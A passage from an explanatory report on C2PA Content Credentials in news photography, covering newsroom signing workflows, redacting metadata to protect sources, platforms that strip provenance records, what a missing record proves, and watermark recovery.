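The programme is meant to ensure that a signing tool makes correct manifests and doesn't sign things it shouldn't. An applicant signs a legal agreement and documents how the product generates and stores its keys and prevents abuse, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains. Products can reach one of two assurance levels, and the certificate states the level, so a validator could show it to readers. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate issuer SSL.com, notes that the higher level often means keeping keys in dedicated security hardware. The discussion of forgery covers how well this testing works in practice.

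A photograph signed in 2025 under the interim list remains valid by the old rules, but according to C2PA's FAQs, validators may ignore that list, so the same file can look trusted in one checker and unrecognised in another. An outlet can add a new manifest to a signed archive photograph without changing the pixels. This shows that the outlet vouches for the file today, but it can't upgrade the camera's original signature.

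#### Software

In July 2026, IPTC listed seven approved signing products that a newsroom could connect to its own systems. As far as IPTC knew, only one of them, from the company Trufo, had built-in support for the publisher's identity signature. IPTC (2026) announced in April that its own WordPress signing tool had also passed the programme. IPTC offers to share what it learned with other news organisations, which may be more useful to a small publisher than the tool itself.

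#### The publisher's certificate and key

A certificate for the identity signature costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and IPTC endorses four issuers. At $2,000 a year, an outlet that publishes 200 pictures a day would pay about 2.7 cents a picture. IPTC expects most of the cost to come from connecting the signing tool to the newsroom's systems. One developer working on that for three months at $10,000 a month would cost $30,000, as much as 15 years of certificates at $2,000 a year.

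The matching secret key needs more protection than most newsroom passwords, because a thief could use it to sign fakes in the outlet's name until the issuer revoked the certificate. The usual precaution is a hardware security module, or a cloud service built on one, which signs on request and never releases the key. But if the publishing system requests a signature for everything that anyone uploads, an attacker who got into one editor's account could publish a signed fake without stealing the key. Requiring a second editor's approval before signing would be a sensible though irritating rule for breaking news pictures.

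#### The list of verified publishers

A certificate shows that a key belongs to a named company, such as "Daily Courier Ltd", but a forger can register a company too. IPTC therefore keeps the Origin Verified News Publisher List, a register of certificates that belong to real news organisations. The Creator Assertions Working Group requires every compliant validator of identity signatures to support this list, among others. IPTC (2024) started the list with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR. Organisations that IPTC already knew could use a fast-track process, and others could certify themselves.

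To join the list, a publisher answers questions about its output and its company, and IPTC approves or rejects the application. IPTC's *Media Provenance* stresses that the list confirms only who a publisher is, not whether its content is true. A propaganda outlet that really is a news publisher could in principle qualify, so a place on the list is not a recommendation. IPTC can also remove publishers. Its credential policy normally gives a publisher up to 30 days to fix a problem, but IPTC can act immediately when safety is at stake.

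### Where the chain breaks

The cryptography is now reliable. Most problems come from the newsroom's other software, which can break the chain of provenance records in two ways.

The more familiar is deletion, which leaves the picture looking like any other unsigned photograph.

A worse failure occurs when a program keeps the manifests but changes the pixels, for example by shrinking the picture without signing the result. The hash then no longer matches, and a validator reports that the file has changed since signing, so an authentic photograph looks as if somebody had tampered with it. A newsroom can cause this by setting its software to preserve all metadata, which is good advice for Exif and IPTC fields, unless the software also signs each new version.

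These are the places to look:

- **Editing programs.** The editor may have to switch on Content Credentials at export. One plug-in or older program in the middle of the job can drop the chain.
- **The asset library.** Some vendors have started to fix the losses that Reuters and CBC suffered here. Norway's Fotoware, for example, announced full C2PA support for its library in September 2026, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026).
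- **The content management system.** It typically makes several sizes of each picture for phones, tablets and computers, and IPTC points out that every one needs its own signature. With six sizes, 200 pictures a day become 1,200 signatures.
- **The delivery network.** If it compresses pictures again on the way to the reader, the hash fails however carefully the newsroom signed them. The newsroom has to turn that feature off for news pictures or have the network do the signing.

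A test picture will find the culprit here too, with a C2PA validator in place of ExifTool at each stage.

#### Signing at the end, and what that costs

CBC/Radio-Canada and Media Cluster Norway, an industry group, led work on a framework for such workflows with more than 20 media organisations. Kaptur reports that the framework recommends adding the organisation's signature at publication, not when a file arrives, so that later steps don't overwrite it. The framework also keeps material from the organisation's own verified sources separate from material that staff find elsewhere, which someone has to check by hand before it is added to the trusted files.

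IPTC goes further with what it calls "clean slate stamping". Just before publication, the newsroom deletes every existing manifest and writes a new one that contains only what it is willing to state publicly. IPTC's reason is that the camera's manifest may give a location or an exact time that could endanger a photographer or a source, and few programs yet support the standard's own method for removing such details.

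This advice is prudent, but following it removes the evidence that matters most in a dispute over whether a photograph is AI-generated. In the worked example, manifests 1 and 2 would disappear along with the camera's signature, and the reader would have only the publisher's word. C2PA's guidance discourages replacing manifests because doing so completely changes a file's recorded history, though it notes that a publisher may sometimes want to leave only its own information.

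A newsroom could keep the full chain for staff photographs of public events, where the camera's data endanger nobody, and use the clean slate for everything else. It should keep the signed camera file in its archive in both cases. When it publishes the original, it can link to it in the new manifest, using the standard's format for storing a web address together with the hash of the file at that address. This would be roughly the link to the source that Wells wanted. The publisher's signature would protect it, and readers who followed it would find the camera's own signature on the original.

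### Newsrooms using the standard in 2026

France Télévisions has gone furthest in public, signing its daily news broadcast as a single video file with a certificate on the IPTC list. It was the only news publisher among IPTC's July 2026 examples of working systems, although IPTC presented these as a selection. IPTC reported that at a meeting in Tokyo in October, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had used C2PA in production for a year.

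The others are mostly at the stage of pilots and demonstrations:

- **CBC/Radio-Canada** and the European Broadcasting Union showed a complete chain for video in Toronto. A Sony camera signed the footage, Adobe Premiere Pro kept the manifests through editing, CBC's own tool signed the result and the Union's player checked it. The ordinary route for photographs on CBC's news site, which still loses their IPTC fields, doesn't seem to have caught up.
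- **The BBC** tested a pre-release version of a Sony signing video camera in 2025, as part of a project called Stamping Your Content. The aim of that project, according to IBC (2025), the trade show that sponsored it, was to provide open-source tools for media organisations and their audiences.
- **Reuters** worked with Sony on a near-live workflow that carries C2PA data through file transfer and production. Sony planned to exhibit it in Amsterdam in September. Three years after the Ukraine trial, this moves the agency's attention from the camera to the newsroom software that caused so much difficulty then.
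- **AFP** hosted a workshop for more than 20 news organisations in Paris in April 2025. Its deputy news director for photography, Eric Baradat, told participants that AFP was committed to letting the public inspect the provenance of its images, as IPTC (2025) reported. That is a statement of intent, and an important one, because an agency that signs its pictures could supply the chain to all its subscribers.

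IPTC's video of the Toronto meeting shows how the provenance chain handles a mix of camera and AI-generated footage. The organisers filmed with a Sony camera that signs its footage, edited in Premiere and added a clip from Adobe's Firefly generator, which signs its output as AI-generated. CBC then signed the finished video as publisher, and IPTC made the verified chain available for inspection. CBC's signature covers both kinds of footage, and only the underlying manifests show which parts are AI-generated.

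The most ambitious target was in Norway, where Helge O. Svela of Media Cluster Norway wanted 80% of the country's media industry to be using C2PA during 2026. When he described this goal in February 2025, no media outlet was fully using the technology, he told Arnesen (2025) in *Det er ikke mulig å bevise hvor bildet mitt kommer fra*. In June 2026, Media Cluster Norway's *Project Reynir Shapes the Global Conversation on Media Provenance* (2026) still described the project as bringing newsrooms and vendors together to implement the standard, which suggests that adoption was short of 80%.

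Most of this work is on video, because broadcasters lead it. A broadcaster can sign one finished programme a day at a single point, whereas a newspaper has to sign hundreds of photographs in several sizes each, many of them from agencies that don't yet send a provenance chain. According to IPTC's *How can a media organisation implement Media Provenance and C2PA?*, the easiest first step is to mark content with the publisher's name at publication. This step alone protects publishers against impostors but gives readers no evidence from the camera.

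### Proving a crop without showing the original

Instead of publishing the original or stripping the chain, an outlet could in principle prove that its published picture came from a signed camera file while keeping that file secret. It would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Call the original picture O, the camera's signature on it s, the camera's public key K and the published picture P. The outlet wants to prove this statement:

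*I know a picture O and a signature s such that s is a valid signature on O under K, and cropping O to the stated rectangle and shrinking it to 1,200 × 800 gives exactly P.*

The outlet's software turns the calculation (hashing the original, testing the signature, cropping, averaging pixels) into a very long list of simple equations whose unknowns are the hidden pixels. Because the software has the original, it can solve the equations easily, and it then compresses the solution into a short proof. Nobody can practically produce a passing proof without a solution, and random numbers mixed into the proof prevent anyone from recovering the hidden pixels from it. To check the proof, a reader's browser needs only the proof itself, P, K and the crop rectangle.

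Because the proof covers the editing itself, nobody has to trust that Photoshop really opened the file it named, as they do with an ordinary provenance chain. An outlet could also disclose that it had cropped away 40% of the frame without showing the bystander in the part it removed.

The obstacle is the amount of computation, since a 30-megapixel picture is about 90 megabytes of pixel data and every byte enters the equations. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) reviews the main systems: PhotoProof, which lets a designer choose the permitted edits, ZK-IMG, which attests to image transformations while keeping the input private, and VerITAS, which can handle large pictures. In their 2024 paper on VerITAS, Datta, Chen and Boneh reported proofs for 90-megabyte pictures:

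| | Time to make one proof | Computing cost | For 200 pictures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer does little extra work, as a camera would | Under an hour | About $0.54 | About $39,000 a year |
| The signer does more work when signing | Under three minutes | About $0.13 | About $9,500 a year |

A browser could check either proof in less than a second. The annual figures scale up the figures for one proof, and the workload in the first row would keep up to nine machines busy around the clock. A large agency could afford that, but an hour is a long wait for a breaking news picture. The outlet could publish immediately and add the proof later, or make proofs only for the few pictures that people dispute.

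The larger difficulty is that these proving times depend on hashes chosen to be easy to prove. C2PA recommends SHA-256, which a camera can compute quickly but which takes many equations to express in a proof. Camera makers would have to add a second kind of signature before newsrooms could get these speeds, and they have taken years to deliver the first.

*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* proposes a signature that stays valid when a photograph is cropped. The signature is smaller and faster to check than a zero-knowledge proof, but it doesn't survive scaling, so it would be valid for the editor's cropped file and not for the scaled web copy.

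Newer work applies the same mathematics to the statements in a manifest instead of the pixels. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a proof that a photograph was taken within a given distance of a public landmark, without revealing the GPS coordinates. A newsroom could, for instance, confirm that a picture was taken somewhere in Kharkiv while keeping the photographer's street private. The work is only a proof of concept, and it relies on the accuracy of the original data. If the camera recorded a false position, the proof would show only that the false position is near the landmark.

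## What to remove before a file is made public

The details that make an original file convincing can also identify or locate people. GPS coordinates accurate to a few metres may show where a source lives. The camera's serial number can link an anonymous picture to holiday photos the photographer posted under their real name. The uncropped frame may include someone the editor had cropped out, such as a neighbour filming from a balcony.

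It is better to decide field by field what to remove, based on who might try to find the people involved and what they already know. Many newsrooms delete all the metadata, which leaves readers nothing to check. A staff photographer at a televised press conference has little to hide, but at a women's refuge, keeping the address secret matters more than any evidence it provides about the picture.

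The desk should remove material only from a copy of the file. It should encrypt and store the untouched original and publish the original's hash, so that it can later show which file it had at the time.

### Field by field

| Data | When to take it out of the public copy | What readers lose | What can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GPS | When it marks a home, a source or a place the photographer still uses | A point to compare with a map | The district or city |
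| Time | When police could match it with street cameras or phone records | A way to line the picture up with other people's videos | The date |
| Serial number | Almost always | A link to the photographer's earlier work | The desk compares it privately and reports the result |
| Photographer's name | When the photographer asks, or works where the state punishes reporters | A personal reputation | The agency's name |
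| Faces | When someone could suffer for having been there | The pixels under the cover | Solid blocks, with the full file held by the desk |
| Number plates | Unless the vehicle is part of the story | Very little | Cover the characters and leave the plate's shape and colour, which often show the country |
| Graphic content | Rarely: put it behind a warning | Often the very part in dispute | A less graphic frame, or a named expert who has seen the full one |
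| Children | By default: face, name, school badge and exact place | The same as for faces and GPS | Solid blocks and a coarser location |

Rounding coordinates to two decimal places leaves an area about a kilometre across, since a degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres. That hides one flat among thousands in a big city but may not hide a house in a village. Shifting each position by a random distance is worse if the photographer keeps working from the same place, because someone who averages 100 positions, each shifted by about a kilometre, can locate that place to within about 100 metres. Readers often need only the place in the picture, so the desk can fill in IPTC's "Location Shown" field and clear "Location Created".

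Rounding the time a photograph was taken gives limited protection, because people can also estimate the time from the sun's height. In the Athens example the sun sank 18 degrees in two hours, so anyone who can measure its height to within 2 degrees can work out the time to within about 13 minutes. Removing the exact second mainly hinders computer searches, such as a search through the records of every phone near a mast.

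Cameras may write the serial number in the maker notes as well as in the ordinary tag, so deleting only one isn't enough. The sensor also leaves a fixed pattern in the pixels that can identify the camera. Shrinking the picture weakens that pattern but doesn't reliably remove it. An outlet therefore shouldn't publish full-size originals from a photographer who has to stay anonymous, even with every metadata field deleted.

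Solid blocks hide faces more safely than blur, because software can sometimes match a lightly blurred face to a clear one. The desk should draw the blocks with a non-AI editing tool, since AI blurring left an OpenAI watermark on Ro Khanna's real football photograph. It should also delete the embedded thumbnail, which may still show the face. The blocks remove little evidence, since four blocks of 200 × 250 pixels cover 0.4% of a 45-megapixel frame and an analyst can test the rest.

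Children need stricter protection than adults because they can't judge how a picture may harm them in twenty years. A parent's consent helps, but it isn't enough if the picture puts the child in danger.

### A protest photograph

Suppose a freelancer photographs a police officer beating a marcher in a capital city where the government jails photographers. The crop shows the officer and the marcher, but the full frame also shows much of the surrounding square.

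| In the original file | In the public copy |
|---|---|
| GPS position of a friend's third-floor flat | The name of the square, as the place shown |
| 16:42:07 | The date |
| Serial number, owner's name, maker notes, thumbnail | Deleted |
| The freelancer's name | The agency's name |
| Faces of the marcher and eleven other people | Solid blocks |
| The officer's face | Visible, because the officer's conduct is the story |
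| A boy on his father's shoulders | Blocks over both faces, since the father identifies the boy |
| Plates of a parked car and a police van | The car's covered, the van's visible |
| Blood on the marcher's shirt | Visible, behind a warning |

Deleting data from the file cannot hide which window the picture was taken from. Someone standing in the square can line up a lamp post with the doorway behind it as they appear in the picture, do the same with another pair of objects, and follow both lines back to where they cross, which is where the camera was. Objects level with the horizon in the picture were at the height of the lens, so they show which floor the camera was on. If the freelancer also has a frame from street level, where hundreds of people stood, the desk should use that instead. Otherwise it should wait until both the freelancer and the friend are safe, or not publish the picture.

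Readers get the edited picture, a reduced uncropped copy with parts blocked out, the hash of the full file and a note listing what the desk removed. They don't get the camera's signature, the sensor noise or the neighbouring frames. The desk can partly make up for this by letting a second news organisation examine the full file and publish its conclusion. World Press Photo's contest relies on similar private checks. A government that calls the picture fake will also call the examiners biased, but the examiners would be risking their own reputation.

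The desk's copy is a danger too. It belongs on a server outside the country, and the freelancer's name should be somewhere else.

### Deleting part of a signed record

C2PA has a procedure for deletion, which it calls redaction. A program can't redact the manifest that it is writing. Only a later program can do so, when it takes in the signed file as its source. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction*, a guide for developers, the later program does the following:

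1. It finds the assertion to delete, such as the one holding the camera's metadata.
2. It removes the assertion or overwrites the contents with zeros, so that a validator can tell a deliberate deletion from a damaged file.
3. It lists the deletion in a new manifest, ideally with a reason, for which there are standard codes such as the presence of personal information.
4. It signs the new manifest.

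The signature on the camera's claim is still valid after an assertion is removed, because the claim contains hashes of the assertions, not the assertions themselves. Readers can see what kind of information was removed. The program can also add a vaguer replacement, such as the city, but the location is then signed by the newsroom's tool, not the camera.

The standard does not allow anyone to delete the file's hash or the list of actions. That list can include the time of each action, so if a camera records the exact second of capture there, a news desk may not redact it. To hide the time, the desk has to use the "clean slate" that IPTC recommends, which removes the camera's signature.

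A picture desk could also easily miss that redaction removes information from the manifest but not from the ordinary Exif data, so the GPS position may still be in the file. If the camera's hash covers the Exif data, deleting the position there stops the public file from matching the hash, and readers have to trust the newsroom's program that the file came from the camera's original. If the hash leaves out the Exif data, the newsroom can delete the position without breaking the match, but the camera's signature never protected the position from being altered.

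An opponent may also be able to guess a deleted location, because its hash stays in the signed claim. If the assertion held only coordinates, they could hash every possible position until one matched. A city 30 kilometres across contains about 900 million one-metre squares, and a good graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes a second. The standard allows but does not require programs to mix 16 or 32 random bytes into an assertion before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible if those bytes are deleted too.

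A watermark in the picture can also link to an older manifest, stored on a server, that still contains the deleted information. C2PA (2024) warns about this in its list of responses to possible harms and recommends that programs add such links only if the user opts in. The desk should find out whether any of its software uploads manifests automatically.

### Signing without identifying the photographer

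Deletion doesn't help if the signature itself points to the photographer. C2PA's principles rule out requiring a person's identity, but its signatures use ordinary X.509 certificates, and whoever issued a certificate can recognise it later. The cryptography engineer Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways around this:

| Method | Can outsiders link two pictures by one signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with the current standard? |
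|---|---|---|---|
| The signer makes the certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures that reveal only chosen facts from a credential (BBS) | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof that an ordinary certificate is valid | No | No | Partly: current validators can't read the result |

Paquin gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that they belong to a network such as AFP's. The agency would rather have no way to tell which member took the picture, because a government could order it to reveal the name. The Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture, but the issuer can still trace each one. The last two methods prevent this, and Paquin has built prototypes of both. Apple's identical signatures hide photographers from outsiders, but Apple keeps its own record of sensors.

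### Exposure and exclusion

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which WITNESS launched in July 2026 and about thirty experts reviewed, presents seven scenarios. In one, a film-maker's editing software puts her name on footage that she means to leak. An earlier version of C2PA's specification stated that creators and publishers "always have control" over which data are included. The film-maker had that control through a settings panel, but she never opened it.

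Another scenario, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, is harder to prevent. A human rights organisation puts its name on ordinary footage but leaves it off footage from a war zone. The same software signs both. A hostile state finds the match in a public index of manifests and works out who was filming, because few people in the region use that software. Checking the war footage field by field would not have revealed the risk. The report also describes a state mapping an activist photographer's movements from the times and places in their published work.

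Signing and checking a file can also leave traces. A program that requests a timestamp from an outside server reveals to that server when and roughly where somebody signed the picture. The specification allows signing entirely offline, but the manifest then lacks the timestamp it needs to remain valid after its certificate expires.

Technical fixes can't do much about WITNESS's concern about the law. Even if the standard stayed the same, a government could refuse credentials to journalists who don't register their identity.

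In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm Than Good*, Gillmor and Stanley (2024) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raise a more fundamental objection, that a system of trusted signatures could become an oligopoly over journalism. Nobody would know whether to trust the signature of an image editor that a teenager wrote at home, so in practice people would trust only Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. If somebody in a poor country or neighbourhood doesn't have the latest devices and films officials committing abuses, the video might be dismissed as untrusted. Gillmor and Stanley also worry that if footage is edited on company servers, police could obtain it from the company before the person who filmed it is ready to release it.

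C2PA largely shares the worry about exclusion. Its harms assessment, C2PA (2024), rates each harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Seven harms rate "high" on every criterion, and five of those concern people outside the system. These include an "implied falsehood" around unsigned pictures and a "two tier trust system" in which small publishers and citizen journalists lose out to media that can afford the tools. Accidental exposure of an activist's location rates slightly lower. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but C2PA promotes the standard and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its harms.

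### Optional use and independent apps

C2PA's main reply is that the standard is optional. It also recommends letting creators preview the information before they sign, and notes that the tools don't require sensitive data. This answers the objection about exposure fairly well, as long as the settings are clear and no law removes the choice. It doesn't answer the objection about exclusion, because staying unsigned becomes a greater disadvantage as more people sign.

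*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a register that stores only picture hashes and coarsened times, with no record of the device or the photographer. This would improve privacy, but the paper concedes that pictures from cameras outside the scheme would still lack the positive verification that others get.

ProofMode is the best-known free app for recording a photograph's provenance. The Guardian Project, a maker of privacy software, has developed it with WITNESS and the design group Okthanks since 2013. Its design goals, set out in Guardian Project's *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”* (2017), suit the publication of originals. The app needs no account or lasting identity, never alters the picture file, and stores the hash, signature and sensor data separately from it. A photographer can therefore publish the picture and give the proof only to an editor, whereas a C2PA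 manifest is normally inside the file.

The proof has to stay private because it reveals more than Exif. Schneier's *“Proof Mode” for your Smartphone Camera* lists GPS position, Wi-Fi and mobile networks, device language and hardware type among its contents. The Guardian Project's newer *Proofmode and C2PA* describes support for C2PA with certificates made on the phone, so no issuer can trace the signer. But AppBrain's *Proofmode* lists only about 14,000 Android downloads, 81 of them in the latest month. Even allowing for iPhones and other sources, one city may have only a handful of users, which is the danger in WITNESS's war-zone scenario.

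The Starling Lab built ProofMode into a version of the messaging app Signal. According to the lab's *ProofMode Authentication*, the app registers each picture's hash on a public ledger when the picture is taken, so an eyewitness can establish its date before deciding whether to show it to anyone.

The Carter Center, which observes elections, tried two capture apps in Venezuela in 2024, one commercial and one open-source. Ingo Boltz, who worked on the mission, describes the results in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*. Cameras that sign their pictures were too expensive. Observers often used the phone's normal camera instead of the apps, especially when hurried. When Boltz tested the pictures, Microsoft's and Adobe's checking sites warned that the open-source app's credentials came from an "unknown" source, because the app's certificate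 wasn't on their lists. Genuine pictures by trained observers looked suspect because of who had made the app, which is a mild version of what the ACLU predicted.

C2PA's newer trust list might accept such an app if its makers can get it through the conformance programme. That wouldn't help an eyewitness with a ten-year-old phone, but a newsroom can examine an original file from any camera, publish a safe copy and sign that copy as publisher.

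## What happens to the record after publication

An outlet loses control of a photograph once somebody shares it. Readers pass news photographs on through social media, group chats and screenshots, and nearly every step creates a new, smaller file without the provenance data. People who argue about whether a photograph is real are usually looking at one of these copies.

### From the news page to a screenshot

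The following usually happens after an outlet publishes the 1,200 × 800 web copy described earlier, keeping its manifests intact and the credit, caption and capture time in the file.

| Step | Exif and IPTC fields | Manifest | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image server makes a smaller copy for phones | Depends on the settings | Lost, or kept but no longer valid, unless the server signs the new copy | File size, software defaults |
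| A reader uploads the picture to a social platform | Mostly deleted; a few rights fields may survive | Usually deleted | Privacy, file size, old software |
| A reader sends it as a photo in a messaging app | Usually deleted | Usually deleted | Speed, privacy |
| A reader sends it as a document in the same app | Kept | Kept | The app doesn't open the file |
| A search engine shows a preview | Absent from the preview | Absent from the preview | The preview is a new, tiny file |
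| A reader takes a screenshot | Replaced by data about the screenshot | Lost | The phone copies only what is on the screen |

An image server can damage a photograph's provenance record without anyone in the newsroom noticing. In July 2026 IPTC's Metawatch crawler found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. One of the 15 no longer matched its manifest, probably because a delivery network had altered it, and another had an expired certificate. Fifteen images are too few to estimate a failure rate, but those two would have looked suspicious to a reader who checked.

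Saving space is a weak reason for platforms to remove provenance records, as it is for publishers. Sending three 15-kilobyte manifests with every view of a picture would cost only about $4,000 for a billion views.

Privacy is a good reason for platforms to delete metadata from uploaded photos, because most people who upload a phone picture have never heard of Exif. But a platform that deletes all metadata to protect them also deletes a newspaper's credit line.

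Sometimes a website has two copies of a file, one with the provenance record and one without. When a journalist at The Decoder downloaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, using the site's download button, the Content Credentials were intact. Right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them.

An eyewitness who sends a picture to a newsroom through a messaging app should attach it as a document, which delivers the file unchanged. The app's ordinary photo button usually destroys the evidence an editor would want. An editor who receives a screenshot should be careful with any date in it, since that is probably when somebody took the screenshot.

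### Fifteen years of uploads, and still no complete record

Since 2013, IPTC has been testing how platforms treat embedded metadata. In *Social Media Networks Stripping Data from Your Digital Photos*, a guest post for the Library of Congress, Riecks reported that several of the more popular services in the first survey deleted it. A neighbour of Riecks lost a computer full of family photographs to a power surge and hoped to recover them from Facebook. The copies there were smaller and all had the date of the download, so the neighbour couldn't put them in order.

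In 2016 IPTC tested how 15 sites handled photo metadata. Ten removed at least some of it from pictures downloaded to a computer, and only Behance, a site for creative portfolios, did well at both keeping and displaying it. In some cases the metadata survived if the picture stayed the same size but disappeared if the site rescaled it. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suspected that the sites' own quality checkers might not know that their software was doing this.

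For the 2019 test, IPTC used a reference picture with a known test value in every field, so that testers could see what a platform had changed. Facebook deleted everything in the newer XMP format and kept a few fields about rights, such as the creator and copyright notice, in the older formats. It also appeared to add two undocumented values. One began with `FBMD` and stayed the same when a second user downloaded the picture and uploaded it again, while the other changed with each upload. A checker who finds `FBMD` in a file can infer that the picture has passed through Facebook, but not where it came from before that.

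Newer tests have focused on AI-generated media, because platforms promised to label it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to open. The reporters posted just one video, once to each platform, but the consistent result leaves little doubt that these platforms usually removed credentials at the time.

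Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. So a missing label doesn't show that the platform failed to read the record.

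In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then worked out from the results which records each platform seemed to read:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Signed C2PA record | Unsigned IPTC field |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read | Ignored |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read from OpenAI, missed from Google | Read |
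| YouTube | About 50% | Read from OpenAI | Ignored |
| TikTok | About a third | Unclear | Ignored |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Ignored | Read |

Meta's generator wrote only the IPTC field, while Google's and OpenAI's put the same information inside a manifest, using different versions of the standard. LinkedIn recognised all the images from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, and Pinterest missed only Google's. Each platform therefore recognised images from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. Most of the failures come from incompatible formats, which engineers can fix. IPTC advises AI companies to write both the field and the manifest, and this advice suits newsrooms too.

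Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining IPTC metadata* that Google and Meta now read IPTC fields to label AI images. Somebody who wants to discredit a genuine news photograph could therefore mark it as AI-generated in the unsigned field and upload it, and a platform that trusts the field might add the label.

None of these recent audits used a photograph from a signing camera. OpenAI's and Canon's manifests have the same format, so platforms that delete OpenAI's probably delete Canon's too. But a platform that checks for AI markers may still do nothing with a record of a real capture. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, although a newsroom with one signing camera could run one in an afternoon.

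### How little a missing record proves

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". That is about right today, but only because so few real pictures have a manifest. A short calculation, using only illustrative inputs, shows how the meaning of a missing manifest would change if more real pictures had one.

Suppose 5% of real pictures reach the reader with a valid record of capture by a camera. Suppose 0.1% of fakes also have one, because a forger stole a key or photographed a screen. The odds that a picture is real are the number of real pictures for each fake, and the record changes them like this:

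- if the picture has a record: 5% ÷ 0.1% = 50, so the odds become 50 times higher
- if it has none: 95% ÷ 99.9% ≈ 0.95, so the odds fall by about 5%

A reader who starts 90% sure a picture is real has odds of 9 to 1. Finding a valid record raises them to 450 to 1, or 99.8%, while finding none lowers them to about 8.6 to 1, or 89.5%, a change too small to notice.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pictures, 9,000 are real. Of these, 450 have a provenance record, as does one of the fakes. Of the 9,549 pictures without a record, 8,550 are real.

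Suppose that cameras sign 90% of real pictures. If all those records survive, a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 10% ÷ 99.9%, or about 0.1. If uploads and screenshots remove two-thirds of the records, only 30% of real pictures arrive with one.

| Share of real pictures that arrive with a record | What a missing record multiplies the odds by | Chance that the picture is real, if the reader starts at 90% |
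|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 89.5% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 86.3% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 47.4% |

So better cameras would hardly change what readers can conclude from a missing record unless platforms also stopped deleting records. But if they did, the exclusion problem would get worse. In the last row, even a reader who started out trusting a real photograph from an old camera ends up thinking it more likely fake than real.

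The actual share is far below 5%. Of the 15 manifests that Metawatch found, OpenAI had signed six, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design tool Canva two. No camera maker or news agency had signed any, although a manifest signed by Adobe or Canva can include an earlier one from a camera. Even if all nine pictures that OpenAI hadn't signed had come from cameras that sign their pictures, which is very unlikely, the share would be 0.13%, and a missing record would barely change the odds.

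The significance of a missing signature depends on how the picture reached the reader. If an outlet signs everything it publishes and a reader downloads a file straight from its site, a missing signature is good evidence that something is wrong. It is no evidence at all if the picture is a screenshot from a group chat. It helps to ask first whether a record could have survived the way the picture was shared.

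### Getting a lost record back

#### Keeping the manifest in the first place

A platform that shrinks a picture can keep the record valid by signing the smaller copy and listing the upload as its parent. A newsroom's publishing tool should do the same, and ordinary web software can. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes three add-ons for Drupal, a free publishing system. One reads the signature on an uploaded file, another records what the editor declares about the use of AI, and the third embeds that declaration in the published copies and signs them. The article is about AI images, but the same arrangement would work for photographs.

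Alternatively, the platform can check the manifest when the file arrives, store it, and show the result beside the picture. This is simpler because the platform doesn't have to sign every resized copy, but readers have to trust the platform's check. It also doesn't help when somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

#### Watermarks

A soft binding puts the link to the record into the picture itself. With an invisible watermark, it works in these steps:

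1. Before publication, the newsroom's software stores the manifest in an online database under an identifier, which might be 100 bits long.
2. It hides the identifier in the picture by making many pixels very slightly lighter or darker in a pattern.
3. Somebody takes a screenshot, and the manifest is gone.
4. A checker's software detects the pattern, reads the identifier and fetches the manifest from the database.
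5. The checker compares the picture in the recovered record with the one on the screen. The hash can't do this job any more, because the pixels have changed.

Damage to the picture flips some of the bits. If each bit independently had a 5% chance of flipping, all 100 would be correct only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the time. Designers therefore use some of the bits for error correction. This makes the identifier shorter, but software can still recover it when several bits are wrong.

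Opinions differ on how durable watermarks are. Young and colleagues judge that watermarks withstand more changes than signed metadata, and recommend combining the two so that a watermark can help recover a stripped manifest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), warns that common screenshot tools and compression software remove watermarks fairly easily. That is probably too pessimistic about good recent watermarks, since developers train them on compressed, resized, cropped and blurred pictures.

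AI editing is a harder problem. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Editing Away the Evidence* that many AI editors add heavy random noise to a picture and then rebuild it to look natural. A watermark is a faint pattern that natural pictures don't have, so the rebuilding tends to remove it, even if the user only asked for a brighter sky.

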